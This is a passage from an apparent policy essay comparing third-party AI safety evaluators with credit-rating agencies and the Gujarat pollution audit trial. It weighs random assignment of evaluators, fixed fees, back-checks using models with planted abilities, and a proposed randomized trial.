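The credit-rating evidence applies best to AI laws that make a favourable result valuable. The first draft of California's SB 813, for example, offered immunity from lawsuits to developers with certified models. The EU Code and Illinois's audit law mainly require someone to do the testing and don't promise a legal privilege for a good result. Developers still prefer favourable results under these laws, but evaluators have less legal benefit to sell them. Requiring an evaluator's approval before release would make that approval a regulatory licence worth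 far more than most credit ratings. A legislature that wanted such a rule would have even more reason to let a regulator choose the evaluator.

Later events are also less likely to expose an AI evaluator's mistakes than a rating agency's. Thousands of bonds mature or default, so researchers could eventually check Moody's ratings against what happened. If an evaluator wrongly finds that a model doesn't help with biological weapons, years may pass without an attack, and the evaluator will appear to have been right. Evaluators may also be more careful with famous models than with obscure ones, as Moody's seems to have been with large companies.

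Assigning AI evaluators at random would be possible but awkward, because few are suitable. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year that could do much the same work. Perhaps three organizations can test a given AI risk well, and one of them may already work for a competitor or have no free staff. Still, choosing at random between even two suitable evaluators would stop a developer from replacing one for being critical. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client, as AI evaluators do. They also note that auditors in a small market have more to gain from a good reputation, though they doubt that reputation is enough without oversight.

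Setting a fixed fee is easier to copy. The low price of Gujarat's audits was a sign that auditors weren't doing the work. An AI regulator could compare what a developer pays with what a serious test costs, and question fees that are too low.

Back-checks are the hardest part to transfer to AI evaluation, because nobody knows the full extent of a model's abilities, whereas a second team can measure a chimney's emissions directly. Suppose one evaluator gets a model to answer 30% of a set of dangerous questions and a second team gets it to answer 55%. The first evaluator missed something, through weak methods, lack of time or dishonesty. But if the second team gets only 20%, that doesn't show whether the first evaluator tried hard enough, and both may have missed abilities that a third team would find. A bonus for agreement, like the one in Gujarat, could also encourage evaluators to copy each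 other's methods and repeat the same mistakes.

A regulator could partly avoid this problem by giving evaluators a model deliberately trained to have a hidden ability. The regulator would then know at least one correct answer. But evaluators might learn to find planted abilities and still miss natural ones, and they would try harder if they recognized the exercise. Regulators could more easily repeat the simpler parts of a test, such as checking that the evaluator used the model version it named and reported all its attempts.

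A similar trial with frontier developers would have far too few companies to compare, but researchers could randomize individual tests instead. Testing three models from each of ten developers for four risks would provide 120 tests. Researchers could randomly assign each test to an evaluator chosen by the developer or one chosen by a regulator. Results from the same company would be correlated, so the trial would be much less precise than Gujarat's, but it could still reveal a large difference between the two groups.

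More truthful audit reports on AI developers might also have less effect than more truthful pollution reports had in Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants risked losing their electricity. A developer that fails its audit in Illinois can keep selling its models and risks only a fine it can easily afford.
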